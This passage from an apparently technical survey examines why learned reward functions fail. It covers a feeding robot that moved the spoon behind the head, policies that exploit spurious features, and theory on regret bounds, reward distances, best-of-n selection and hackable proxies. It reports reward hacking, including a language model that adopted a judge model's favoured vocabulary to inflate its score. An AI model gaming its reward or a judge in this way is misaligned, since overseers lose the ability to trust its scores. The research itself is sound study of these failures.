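| Learned reward's score for the policy trained on the true reward | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

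A policy can fail because its reward is wrong, or because the learning algorithm never found the behaviour that the reward favours. The last two rows show that the reward was wrong here. In feeding, the bad policy scored 277 under the learned reward and the good one only 124. If the algorithm had just failed to find the good policy, the good policy would have had the higher score. Even an algorithm that started from the good policy could have raised its score by switching to the bad one.

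The same test gave the opposite result on a fourth task, HalfCheetah, in which a simulated robot runs and the true reward depends almost entirely on its forward speed. With the largest dataset, the good policy scored 816 under the learned reward, while the policy trained on that reward scored only 191. The learned reward was roughly right, and the learning algorithm had failed to optimise it. With only 780 comparisons, though, the reward was misidentified on this task too.

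More data helped with feeding, but not enough. The success rate rose from 6 per cent with 780 comparisons to 44 per cent with 7,140 and 60 per cent with 52,326. For itch scratching, the rate never rose much above 1 per cent.

### How the spoon ended up behind the head

The true reward penalises distance between the spoon and the mouth. The network received the difference between their positions along each axis instead of the distance itself, so it had to learn that a gap in either direction is equally bad.

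Let d be the spoon's position in centimetres along the head's front-to-back axis, with the mouth at 0, negative values in front of the face and positive values behind it. Ignoring the other axes, the true penalty is −|d|, which equals d when the spoon is in front of the face. A network that rewards d therefore makes the same predictions as one that rewards −|d|, as long as the spoon never passes the mouth.

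In the training data, d was almost never positive, because a robot that feeds someone approaches from the front. At d = −20, the true and learned terms are both −20, and at the mouth both are 0. But at d = 10 the true term is −10, while the learned term is +10, which is higher than its value at the mouth and rises with every further centimetre. The optimised policy therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the head and sometimes behind it.

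Tien and colleagues confirmed this diagnosis with a saliency map, which shows how much the learned reward changes when each input changes slightly. They took the method from *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020). A correct reward would rise as the spoon approached the mouth and fall once the spoon had passed it, but the learned reward rose at a nearly constant rate throughout.

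In Reacher, the policy folded the arm and spun it. In the training data, states with a high true reward happened to have slightly higher rotation speeds, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. This did little harm on the training data, where the network still correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target. But the arm could spin much faster than it had in training, and at those speeds the speed term outweighed everything else despite its small weight. In itch scratching, the network gave too much weight to the movement of two joints, and the robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch.

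### What makes misidentification worse

Tien and colleagues then changed the conditions one at a time. The Reacher network had received joint angles, rotation speeds and the target's coordinates, none of which affect the true reward. Removing these distractors greatly improved the policy, which did worse the more of them the researchers left in. Removing distractors did not help with feeding. The network's main error there concerned the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the patient does care about.

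Wrong answers also had a large effect. One simulated user followed the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, another gave slightly less weight to the early part of each trajectory, another skipped pairs in which both attempts were bad, and another gave the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. The policies became much worse, while test accuracy stayed high. With the Boltzmann user and the one who skipped pairs, accuracy was at least as good as with a user who answered perfectly. The Boltzmann user got fewer than 3 per cent of the pairs wrong, yet collecting more of this user's answers seemed to make the policy worse. Some networks with 99.5 per cent accuracy on validation data led to worse policies than networks with 98.5 per cent that had learned from less data. A designer who chose the more accurate reward could therefore end up with the worse policy.

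Hiding information from the reward network did the most damage. In this experiment, unlike the main one, a feeding reward based on all the relevant features worked well, with the policy succeeding 97 per cent of the time. When the network could not observe what happened to the food, success fell to 4 per cent. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. Yet a policy without that information succeeded 99 per cent of the time when it trained on the true reward. Information about the food was therefore necessary for learning what the patient wanted, even though the robot could feed the patient without it.

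Itch scratching failed for another reason. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since its last contact and does not press too hard. The network had all the information it needed to recognise a scratch, but it still failed when Tien and colleagues gave it more data, more capacity and perfect answers, and removed the distractors. The policy improved sharply only when they added an input that directly indicated whether the robot had just scratched. They suspect that the network learned simple patterns that involve a few variables and hold throughout a trajectory before it could learn a condition that combines many variables.

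### Evidence that the policy leaves the training data

Distribution shift is the common explanation for these failures. The learned reward is accurate on behaviour like that in the training data, but optimisation moves the policy to behaviour where the reward is inaccurate. To measure the shift, Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the states and actions in 50 training trajectories from those in 50 trajectories of the optimised policy. They used the classifier's outputs to estimate the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets in each direction, then added the two estimates.

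In feeding, hiding the food raised this figure from 4.7 to 45.7, and replacing the perfect user with the Boltzmann user raised it to 13.2. In itch scratching, it was 15.6 without the input for a successful scratch and 8.6 with it. But a worse reward did not always come with a larger shift. In Reacher with the largest dataset, the Boltzmann user produced a slightly smaller shift than the perfect user.

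Tien and colleagues found more direct evidence using EPIC, a measure of the distance between two rewards that depends on the states used for the comparison. In the feeding task, the reward learned from the Boltzmann user was closer to the true reward on the training data than the one learned from perfect answers (0.136 against 0.165), but further from it on the states that the optimised policies visited (0.164 against 0.130).

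These results come from simulated people, small networks with at most a few dozen inputs, and three training runs per condition. In the main experiments, the simulated person also gave every answer before the policy began to train. Christiano and colleagues had kept asking people about the policy's latest behaviour, and anyone who saw a spoon behind a patient's head would presumably object. Tien and colleagues ran a preliminary test of this remedy. In each of 50 rounds, the simulated person compared ten new trajectories with one another and with the old ones, and then the reward and the policy trained further. Test error stayed very low, but the policy still performed poorly. This single test does not establish that the remedy fails in general, especially since Christiano and colleagues had learned most of their tasks this way.

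A learned reward that works for the policy trained alongside it may still be wrong elsewhere. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) showed that some of these rewards cannot train a new policy from scratch. How badly they failed depended on the reward model's design and the trajectories in its training data. The paper recommends retraining a policy from scratch as a routine test, since the original policy's success can hide the error.

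### When the data favour the wrong explanation

Tien and colleagues found spurious features that had arisen by accident. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) deliberately built them into a benchmark of six small grid worlds. "Offline" means that the reward model learns from a fixed collection of recordings. In three of the worlds, the agent carries a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. Most recordings show the agent walking to the goal and stopping there, so calm water predicts success, although stopping anywhere would calm it. In the other three, a cue such as the position of the goal or the colour of a key is reliable in 90 per cent of the training layouts but not in the test layouts. The benchmark limits low-scoring recordings to at most a tenth of the data, because real datasets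 contain few examples of serious failures.

With the same kind of data, standard preference learning sometimes learned the right goal and sometimes the planted one. In a grid with lava, its average return over five runs was 8.7, with a standard deviation of 12.8. Good and bad results differed in how many runs learned the wrong goal. In a larger test, six of 25 runs failed.

Chen and colleagues proposed a method that ranks recordings instead of comparing random pairs. It keeps a list sorted from best to worst and selects the new recording whose place in the list would give the most information about the reward. If the list has ten entries, about four questions can place an eleventh, and the answers imply how it compares with all ten. In the lava grid the average return rose to 17.7, with a standard deviation of only 2.0. In the larger test two runs out of 25 failed instead of six, though that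 difference could still be due to chance (p = 0.08). A variant that chose informative pairs but did no ranking failed as often as the standard method. The ranking also relies on consistent answers, and the simulated people in these tests made few mistakes.

The standard method became equally steady when Chen and colleagues gave it 1,500 comparisons, rather than the 300 their own method used. Extra data can help if some of it contradicts the cue. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, tested a case where none of it does. Their simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, and within each task the larger cube was always the same colour in training. For picking up a cube, the learned reward ranked 98 per cent of new pairs correctly while the colours stayed the same, and 54 per cent after the researchers swapped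 them. When the reward model worked from camera images, accuracy fell from 83 to 17 per cent, so it usually gave the wrong cube the higher score. Accuracy fell much less on some other tasks. Increasing the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 barely improved the methods that learned from preferences alone.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, offer a theory of why the problem can persist. They analyse simplified policies trained by direct preference optimisation, a method that adjusts a language model to fit people's comparisons without a separate reward network. Take the difference between the preferred and the rejected option in each comparison, and split it into a part that matters to the person, Δc, and a spurious part, Δs. The model comes to rely on the spurious part if either

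E[Δs] ≠ 0 or E[Δs·Δc] ≠ 0.

The first condition holds if, for example, preferred answers are longer on average. The second holds if length tends to vary with quality, so that some of quality's power to predict the choice carries over to length. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Selective Tie Learning* that both conditions are properties of the data source, so collecting more comparisons from it does not remove them.

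Their remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of options that are equally good but differ in the spurious feature. Each option counts as the winner half the time, so training on the pair pushes the weight on that feature towards zero. The 2026 follow-up found that a small number of well-chosen ties reduces reliance on the feature about as much as a larger number chosen at random. A tie has no effect if the model already scores both options equally, so the selection rule that takes the least compute is to pick the ties whose scores differ most.

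Hwang and colleagues instead paired each preference with a reason, such as "the cube is larger", and trained the network to explain the choice using only the part of its representation that lined up with that reason. This raised accuracy on picking with the colours swapped from 54 to 82 per cent, or to 78 per cent when only a quarter of the preferences came with reasons. The reasons were synthetic and always correct, whereas people often misreport why they chose something.

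Both remedies work only if someone knows which features matter. One reader of *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the method on the forum LessWrong, imagined carefully inspecting two answers to judge whether they tie. The person who replied conceded that training on such ties cannot correct errors that the inspection misses. With the feeding robot, a tie between a spoon ten centimetres in front of the mouth and one ten centimetres behind it would have taught the network that direction does not matter, but someone would first have had to think of putting the spoon behind the head.

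### Reward models that judge robots from video

A general-purpose reward model could avoid these narrow datasets. Roboticists now train large vision-language models to score how well a robot follows an instruction. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained one on more than a million trajectories, including many failures, from 21 kinds of robot.

These models also reward the wrong things. *RoboReward* (2026), which introduced a competing model, reports that Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave full marks to a robot that should have placed a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it in the air above. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a robot trained on a vision-language model's scores collected increasing reward in a nut-assembly task but never completed it. Liang and colleagues found that the RoboReward model often gave its highest score to a robot that picked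 up the wrong object. Training on RoboReward's scores raised a real robot's success rate from 20 to 55 per cent, while training on Robometer's scores gave 85 per cent.

Robometer has a similar weakness. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used it to train a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already slightly open. They counted an attempt as a wrong-object failure if the robot opened the upper drawer further and did not complete the task. Before training, 17.2 per cent of attempts succeeded and 14.1 per cent were wrong-object failures. They then trained policies on different rewards, evaluated each on 512 simulated attempts, and tested some on a physical robot. On the physical robot, the initial policy succeeded in 10.8 per cent of trials and opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 per cent.

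| Reward used in training | Success in simulation (change in points) | Wrong-object failures in simulation (change in points) | Success on the physical robot | Wrong-object failures on the physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 | not tested | not tested |
| Simulator's own record of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 | 20.0% | 10.0% |
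| Robometer, with other objects put back | +14.1 | +1.9 | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Measuring the success rate of the policies that Tien and colleagues trained would have shown that something was wrong. But here, the success rate rose even as the robot became more likely to open the wrong drawer.

Robometer's accuracy gave no warning either. On the initial policy's attempts, a random success scored higher than a random failure 85 per cent of the time. But 352 of the 424 failures were attempts that had achieved little, and these were easy to recognise. Successes outscored them about 91 per cent of the time, and outscored the 72 wrong-object failures only 54 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. The overall figure is a weighted average:

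0.83 × 0.91 + 0.17 × 0.54 ≈ 0.85.

When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle one. Its scores reflected that the task was to open a drawer, but not which drawer the instruction named.

Successes did score slightly higher than wrong-object failures on average, so it may seem odd that training increased both. The reason is that both scored far above the typical attempt. If training keeps the policy close to its starting point, as a KL penalty does, the new probability of an attempt τ is roughly proportional to

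p₀(τ)·exp(r(τ)/β),

where p₀(τ) is its probability before training, r(τ) is its reward, and a smaller β means stronger optimisation. When optimisation is weak, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward exceeds the average over all the attempts it could replace. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61, while the average over all attempts was 0.32. Training therefore replaced attempts that achieved little with both. In five runs from another starting policy, 302 such failures turned into successes and 189 into wrong-object failures.

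This rule requires only the initial policy's attempts, so Luo and colleagues could make predictions with it before training. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block while ignoring a decoy. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, so when it stacked the decoy, it usually did so instead of stacking the target. The rule flagged one of three cube arrangements. In that arrangement, decoy stacks averaged 0.67 and target stacks 0.55. Training on Robometer raised decoy stacks from 20 to 69 per cent there and eliminated them in the other two arrangements. The rule's predictions were right in all nine studies across both tasks, though the researchers made two of the predictions after training.

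They also used the rule to design a repair. After each simulated attempt, they moved every object that the instruction did not name back to its starting position, rendered the images again and scored the new images with Robometer. A robot that had opened the wrong drawer now appeared to have done nothing, and the average score of wrong-object failures fell to 0.19, below the overall average of 0.27. As the table shows, training on these scores worked about as well as training on the simulator's own record. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object had moved, failed on the drawer task because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers. The repair requires training in simulation, because images of a real attempt cannot be rendered again with the objects moved back. The resulting policies still kept their advantage on the physical robot.

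The evidence covers only two tasks, with between one and eight training runs for each reward. The physical trials also leave a wide margin of error: the rate of wrong-object failures was 14 percentage points higher with Robometer than with the simulator's record, with a 95 per cent interval from about 4 to 25. The check before training can detect only mistakes that the initial policy already makes. It worked on the drawers because the robot was already opening the wrong one in 14 per cent of attempts. The reward that sent the spoon behind the patient's head would probably have passed the check, because the spoon had gone there in hardly any of the attempts available before training.

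## Why a small error in the reward can cause a large loss

The harm a slightly wrong reward can do depends on where the error is small. A robot that maximises the inferred reward loses little if that reward is nearly right in every situation that could arise, but it can lose almost everything if the reward is nearly right only on average, or only in situations that people have already judged. Tests of learned rewards usually measure average error.

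### An error that is small everywhere

Suppose the inferred reward is never more than ε away from the true reward, whatever the state and action. For any policy π, let J(π) be its true expected return and Ĵ(π) its expected return under the inferred reward. The two can differ by ε at the first step, γε at the second, γ²ε at the third, and so on. Therefore

|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε / (1 − γ).

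This is part of the simulation lemma, which *CS234 ProblemSession1 Solutions* (from a Stanford course on reinforcement learning) credits to Kearns and Singh (2002). The full lemma also covers errors about how the world responds to actions.

Now let π* be the policy with the highest true return and π̂ the policy with the highest inferred return. The regret is J(π*) − J(π̂). Adding and subtracting the inferred returns, a step that lecture notes from UC Santa Barbara also use, splits it into three parts:

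J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The first and last brackets are each at most ε / (1 − γ), by the inequality above. The middle bracket cannot be positive, because no policy has a higher inferred return than π̂. So

regret ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ).

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the regret is at most 0.02 / 0.01 = 2. If the true reward lies between 0 and 1 at every step, a policy can earn up to 100, so a loss of 2 is modest. The regret can reach this limit. Suppose one action truly earns 0.51 a step and another earns 0.49, and the robot rates both at 0.50. Each rating is off by 0.01, but the robot may choose the second action forever and lose 0.02 a step, for a discounted total of exactly 2.

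However, two points can be a large share of what is at stake. If the patient wants only one mouthful, worth 4 points at the start, two points is half the total.

The guarantee also requires the error to be small in every state the robot could reach, including states nobody has seen. The learned feeding reward was accurate when the spoon was in front of the mouth but wrong by 20 when it was ten centimetres behind. With γ = 0.99, an ε of 20 allows a regret of 4,000, so the guarantee gives no protection.

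A small error in the reward's parameters does not guarantee a small loss either. Hong and colleagues measured error that way, and acknowledged that a reward may not change smoothly with its parameters. Even when it does, a small error in a weight becomes a large error in the reward if the feature it multiplies can grow large, as happened with the spinning arm in Reacher.

### Close in value, opposite in effect

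*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple reason to distrust numerical closeness between rewards. For any reward R and a tiny positive number ε, the rewards εR and −εR are almost equal everywhere, yet they rank policies in opposite orders.

In the feeding example, careful feeding has a true return of 3 and hasty feeding has a true return of 2. Scaling the reward by 0.001 makes these returns 0.003 and 0.002, and reversing its sign then makes them −0.003 and −0.002. The reversal changes each return by at most 0.006, but a robot that maximises the reversed reward feeds the patient hastily. The regret bound still holds, since the patient loses only 0.001 in these units. But the units are arbitrary, and 0.001 is the entire difference in return between careful and hasty feeding. Whether an error is small therefore depends on its size relative to the gap in return between good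 and bad policies.

Conversely, scaling or shaping a reward can change its values enormously without changing how it ranks policies.

One way round the problem is to train a policy on the inferred reward and watch what the policy does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that this can mislead in both directions. A good reward looks bad if the learning algorithm fails to optimise it, and a bad reward can also look good. Suppose a person prefers state A to B and B to C, but the robot has learned to rank C above B, with A still highest. The robot goes to A, so nobody notices the error until A becomes unreachable and the robot goes to C, the worst of the three.

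### Distances between rewards

What researchers want, as Skalse and Abate put it, is a distance that is small if and only if optimising the inferred reward would be safe. Gleave and colleagues proposed EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It has two steps, and the first removes any potential shaping by replacing each reward R with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

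where S and S′ are random states and A is a random action. If shaping lowers every reward for leaving state s by some amount, it lowers the average R(s, A, S′) by the same amount, and the subtraction cancels the change. The terms for s′ cancel similarly, and the last term removes any constant.

The second step draws transitions (a state, an action and the next state) from a chosen "coverage distribution" and computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards. The distance is

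D = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

Correlation does not depend on scale, so the distance between R and 1,000R is 0, while the distance between εR and −εR is 1, the maximum, because their correlation is −1.

Gleave and colleagues proved that, when the states and actions are finite in number, a robot that optimises the wrong reward has a regret of at most

16·K·‖R‖₂·D / (1 − γ).

‖R‖₂ is the overall size of the true reward, and K measures how poorly the coverage distribution represents what the optimal policies do. K multiplied by a transition's share of the coverage distribution must be at least the probability that either optimal policy makes that transition at any given time. Suppose a transition with the spoon behind the head makes up one ten-thousandth of the coverage distribution, and the optimised robot is certain to make it at a particular time. Then K is at least 10,000, and D would have to be tiny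 for the bound to be useful. If the coverage distribution omits the transition, no value of K is large enough and there is no bound. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions, which requires someone to judge in advance what is plausible.

Skalse and colleagues found two further weaknesses. The bound depends on ‖R‖₂, which shaping can make very large while the best and worst policies remain almost equally good. A robot could then perform almost as badly as the worst policy, and its loss would still be small relative to ‖R‖₂. EPIC can also assign a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically in every environment, so a large distance does not necessarily mean danger.

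STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that use the dynamics of a particular environment to compare reward functions.

1. Among all the rewards that differ from R only by shaping and by redistribution over chance outcomes, take the one whose ‖R‖₂ is smallest.
2. Divide it by its own size, unless it is zero everywhere.
3. Do the same for the second reward, and take half the distance between the results.

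These steps remove all the differences that leave the ranking of policies unchanged, so the distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank every policy in the same order. Skalse and colleagues proved more than that. Let d be the distance between the true and inferred rewards, and suppose a robot moves from policy π₁ to a policy π₂ that is at least as good under the inferred reward. The true loss satisfies

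J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U·(max J − min J)·d,

where max J and min J are the true returns of the best and worst policies, and U is a constant for the environment. This measures the loss against what was at stake, as the example of εR and −εR requires. There is a matching result in the other direction. Some pair of policies always produces a loss of at least L·(max J − min J)·d, for another positive constant L. So a small STARC distance is both necessary and sufficient for a low worst-case loss, and any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

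That seems to conflict with Gleave and colleagues' remark that no distance between rewards can set a lower limit on regret in arbitrary environments. If every action leads to a random state, all policies have the same expected return, so optimising the wrong reward causes no regret. STARC avoids the conflict because it takes the environment's dynamics into account, so every pair of rewards in that environment is at distance 0.

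A STARC distance depends on the environment's dynamics, so a designer who does not know where the robot will work cannot compute the relevant one. EPIC was built for that situation. Skalse and colleagues don't regard the dependence on dynamics as a serious limitation, because anyone evaluating a reward in a new environment can use samples of its transitions. However, those samples can be collected only once the environment is available.

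In 49,152 comparisons between rewards in small random worlds, each with 32 states and four actions, EPIC had a correlation of 0.778 with regret, while a STARC distance built with the same norms had a correlation of 0.856. The STARC distance was hard to estimate in the continuous Reacher task, which the proofs do not cover. The estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90 instead of the correct value of 0, on a scale where opposite rewards are 2 apart. The estimates still put four altered rewards in the expected order.

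Neither distance helps directly if nobody knows the true reward, as is usual outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing several learned rewards, because a larger cluster is more likely to be correct. That advice seems weak if the rewards come from similar data. Networks that all learned from recordings in which the larger cube was red could agree closely and all be wrong.

### An error that is small on average

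Suppose there are 1,000 options. For 999 of them, the inferred reward is correct and lies between 0 and 1. The last option is a disaster with a true reward of −100 but an inferred reward of +2. The mean error is 102 / 1,000, or about 0.1.

Other common measures look even better. Of the 499,500 possible pairs of options, the inferred reward misorders only the 999 that include the disaster, so it ranks 99.8 per cent of pairs correctly. A designer who checked 60 options at random would have a 94 per cent chance of finding no error. Yet a robot that picks the best-rated option from the whole list picks the disaster every time.

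A weaker optimiser is less likely to find it. Suppose the robot draws n options at random, returning each to the list before the next draw, and takes the one with the highest rating. The chance that the disaster is among them is

1 − 0.999ⁿ,

and if it is among them, the robot picks it, because no other rating exceeds 1. The table assumes that the other 999 values lie evenly between 0 and 1.

| Options drawn (n) | Chance of picking the disaster | Average rating of the pick | Average true value of the pick |
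|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.92 | −0.10 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.09 | −8.6 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.63 | −62.9 |

Drawing two options is better than drawing one, because the robot gains more from choosing the better ordinary option than it loses from the slightly higher risk. Beyond two options, the average true value falls while the average rating keeps rising. The inferred reward is the same in every row, and only the amount of searching changes.

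Best-of-n sampling, a standard way to use a language model, also takes the highest-rated of several random draws. The language model writes n answers and a reward model rates them. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proved that a small average error in the reward model's ratings limits what any such method can achieve, however much computation it uses.

A reward model can have a small average error and still be very wrong about a rare answer. Let ε² be its mean squared error over the answers the language model normally writes. An answer that the language model writes with probability p contributes p·e² to this average, where e is the reward model's error on that answer, so e can be as large as ε / √p. If ε is 0.01 and the answer appears once in 10,000 attempts, e can be 1, which is enough to give a worthless answer a perfect score on a scale from 0 to 1.

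The theorem replaces 1/p with a more general quantity C, which measures how rarely the language model writes the kind of answers that a better policy would give. For a policy that always gives one particular answer, C is exactly 1/p. Whatever the selection method, there is some true reward and some reward model with mean squared error ε² for which the loss, compared with the better policy, is at least

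¼·√(C·ε²).

With C = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.25, and with C = 100 and the same reward model error, it is 0.025. An inferred reward that is accurate enough to choose among ordinary answers may therefore be too inaccurate to find exceptional ones. This is again a worst case, since the theorem requires only that one such pair of rewards exists. Huang and colleagues note that mean squared error may not be the most informative measure, so their limits may be pessimistic.

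### Disappointment without harm

When a robot picks the option it rates highest, that option will usually be worth less than its rating, even if the robot's ratings are unbiased. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Suppose 100 options are equally good, and each rating equals the true value plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each rating is right on average, but the highest of the 100 probably includes positive noise, and on average it exceeds the true value by about 2.5.

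In this example every option is equally good, so the regret is zero even though the robot expected 2.5 points more than it got.

Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options. When all three were equally good, the winner's rating was too high by 0.85 on average. When the true values were one standard deviation apart, it was too high by 0.54, according to their 2007 correction of the 0.22 in the original paper, and the best option had the highest rating 73 per cent of the time. If the true values are −1, 0 and 1, choosing by rating therefore gives an average true value of at least 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46, even if every wrong choice is the worst option, compared with 0 for choosing at random. So the person is better off with the optimiser but still gets less, on average, than the ratings predicted.

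With noise like this, a higher rating is always evidence of a higher true value, so drawing more options does not lower the expected true value of the one picked. The list of 1,000 is different because the option rated 2 is the worst one. Errors that are occasionally enormous can also stop a higher rating from being evidence of a higher true value, even if the errors are independent of true value.

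Smith and Winkler proposed adjusting the ratings with Bayes' rule, which pulls each one towards the value expected beforehand. Suppose that true values vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and that the noise in the ratings has the same standard deviation. The best estimate of an option's value is then half its rating. If all the ratings are equally noisy, the adjustment removes the disappointment but does not change the choice, though it can change it if some ratings are noisier than others. An option rated 2.5 with a noise level of 1 has an adjusted value of 1.25, while one rated 2.0 with a noise level of 0.5 has an adjusted value of 1.6, so the robot should take the second. To make the adjustment correctly, the designer must know how large the errors are and where they occur, and a designer whose reward contains a spurious feature does not know this.

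Working systems can also fall short of what their scores suggest without measurable harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a language model whose job included finding defects and giving reasons, which another model judged. A change to the prompt raised the share of reasons that passed from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, because the first model had begun using vocabulary that the judging model favoured. The first model's precision in identifying defects did not change, so anyone who relied on the score would have overestimated the system.

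### When stronger optimisation makes things worse

Wrong ratings do no harm if they leave the options in the right order. Wahi gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. If every option is rated five points too high, the robot chooses as it would with the true values, however many options it examines. But the constant must be the same for each option as a whole. A robot that wrongly receives an extra point for every second of feeding has a reason to make the meal last longer.

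Wahi also argues that where an error lies matters more than how far optimisation moves a system from its starting behaviour. Suppose the inferred reward rates the disaster in the list of 1,000 at 0.5 instead of 2. The error on that option is still about 100 and the mean error is still about 0.1, but stronger optimisation now makes the robot safer. Its chance of picking the disaster is 1 in 1,000 with a single random draw and about 1 in 50,000 if it takes the highest-rated of ten draws. If it examines the whole list, it avoids the disaster, since hundreds of options have higher ratings.

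*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four possible curves for how the average true reward changes as selection becomes stronger. The analysis covers best-of-n sampling and other methods that steadily shift probability towards higher-rated answers.

- The true reward rises throughout, as it does when the ratings are in the right order.
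- It rises at first and then falls, as in the table above. Khalaf and colleagues call this reward hacking, and call the turning point the hacking threshold. In the table, it is at n = 2.
- It falls at first and then rises, which they call reward grokking. This can happen if fairly high ratings go to bad answers and the very highest go to good ones.
- It falls from the start, as it would if the ratings were in reverse order.

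They call their theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but a wrong proxy can still produce the first curve. Under the theorem, the curve either keeps going in one direction or changes direction once. If that is right, a designer who can measure the true reward on a sample of answers can look for a single best value of n.

Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any true reward that is bounded and never negative, which is too general. A counterexample is the list with the disaster rated at 2, plus an option that is drawn once in 100,000 times, is worth 10 and has a rating of 3. (Adding 100 to every true value would make them all non-negative without changing the shape of the curve.) The average true value of the pick rises until n = 2, drops below −90 when n is a few thousand, and then climbs towards 10 as the robot becomes almost certain to find the rare option, so it changes direction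 twice. For best-of-n sampling, the theorem holds if the average true value, plotted against the rating, changes direction at most once. Without that condition, a designer who saw the true reward improve with more selection could not assume that it would change direction at most once more.

### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy could never mislead an optimiser at all. They call two rewards hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

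J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. If no pair of policies allows this, the proxy is unhackable. Even then, two policies may have the same proxy return when one is better under the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, it is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or does not. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together. A proxy that ignores small differences in value between rooms can also be safe or unsafe. Suppose the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy gives 1 for each. The proxy then never ranks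 a worse set of rooms above a better one. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy wrongly favours the attic and bedroom together, worth 2.5, over the kitchen alone.

The first of these proxies becomes hackable once the robot can choose its actions at random. One robot might always clean only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten. Because the proxy ignores the kitchen, the first robot scores higher, at 1 against 0.9, even though its true return is lower, at 1 against 1.9.

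Skalse and colleagues proved that this is general. If a robot can choose any policy, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. If we use these frequencies as coordinates, the policies fill a region, and a reward's return rises fastest in one direction within that region unless it is the same for every policy. If both rewards have such a direction and the two directions differ, some small change of policy raises one return and lowers the other.

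Restricting the robot to policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or to policies with almost no randomness, does not allow a useful unhackable proxy, because both sets still contain policies that can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set. Restricting it to a finite list of policies does allow one, as with the first cleaning robot.

Since an inferred reward almost never ranks every policy correctly, the theorem implies that almost every inferred reward is hackable, but not that optimising one will do harm. The paper describes hackability as "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition ignores how much true reward is lost and how likely an optimiser is to find the policies involved. It also counts excellent policies that the proxy undervalues, which are often irrelevant. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to discover a policy that solves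 climate change, so it hardly matters if its reward undervalues one.

The feeding robot that sets the penalty for a spill at 1 point instead of 1.5 still feeds the patient carefully, but its reward is hackable. If the penalty for waiting is 0.1 points per second, the robot would wrongly accept a spill that saved between 10 and 15 seconds. In a longer task where one spill could save 12 seconds, the robot would spill and harm the patient, though the loss would be only 0.3 points each time.

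The theorem therefore gives limited support to the warning that slight errors are catastrophic. It shows that an inferred reward that is not exactly right offers no absolute guarantee, but a loss of 0.3 points violates that guarantee just as a disaster does. Skalse and colleagues mention an argument by Nick Bostrom and others that even slight errors could be catastrophic because powerful optimisers would tend to seek power. They wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet established this rigorously.

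## Why things the inferred reward leaves out are damaged

When the feeding robot's inferred reward omitted the penalty for spills, the robot spilled food because hasty feeding saved five seconds. Its reward did not favour spilling, but the robot was indifferent to spills and short of time. This combination explains many negative side effects, which are harms to something the person values but the optimised reward ignores. A robot that is merely indifferent to a photograph across the room has no reason to touch it. The photograph is at risk only if it stands in the way, or if protecting it takes time, space or energy that could raise the robot's score. Amodei and colleagues warned in 2016 that a machine may then cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage.

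### Trading away what the proxy omits

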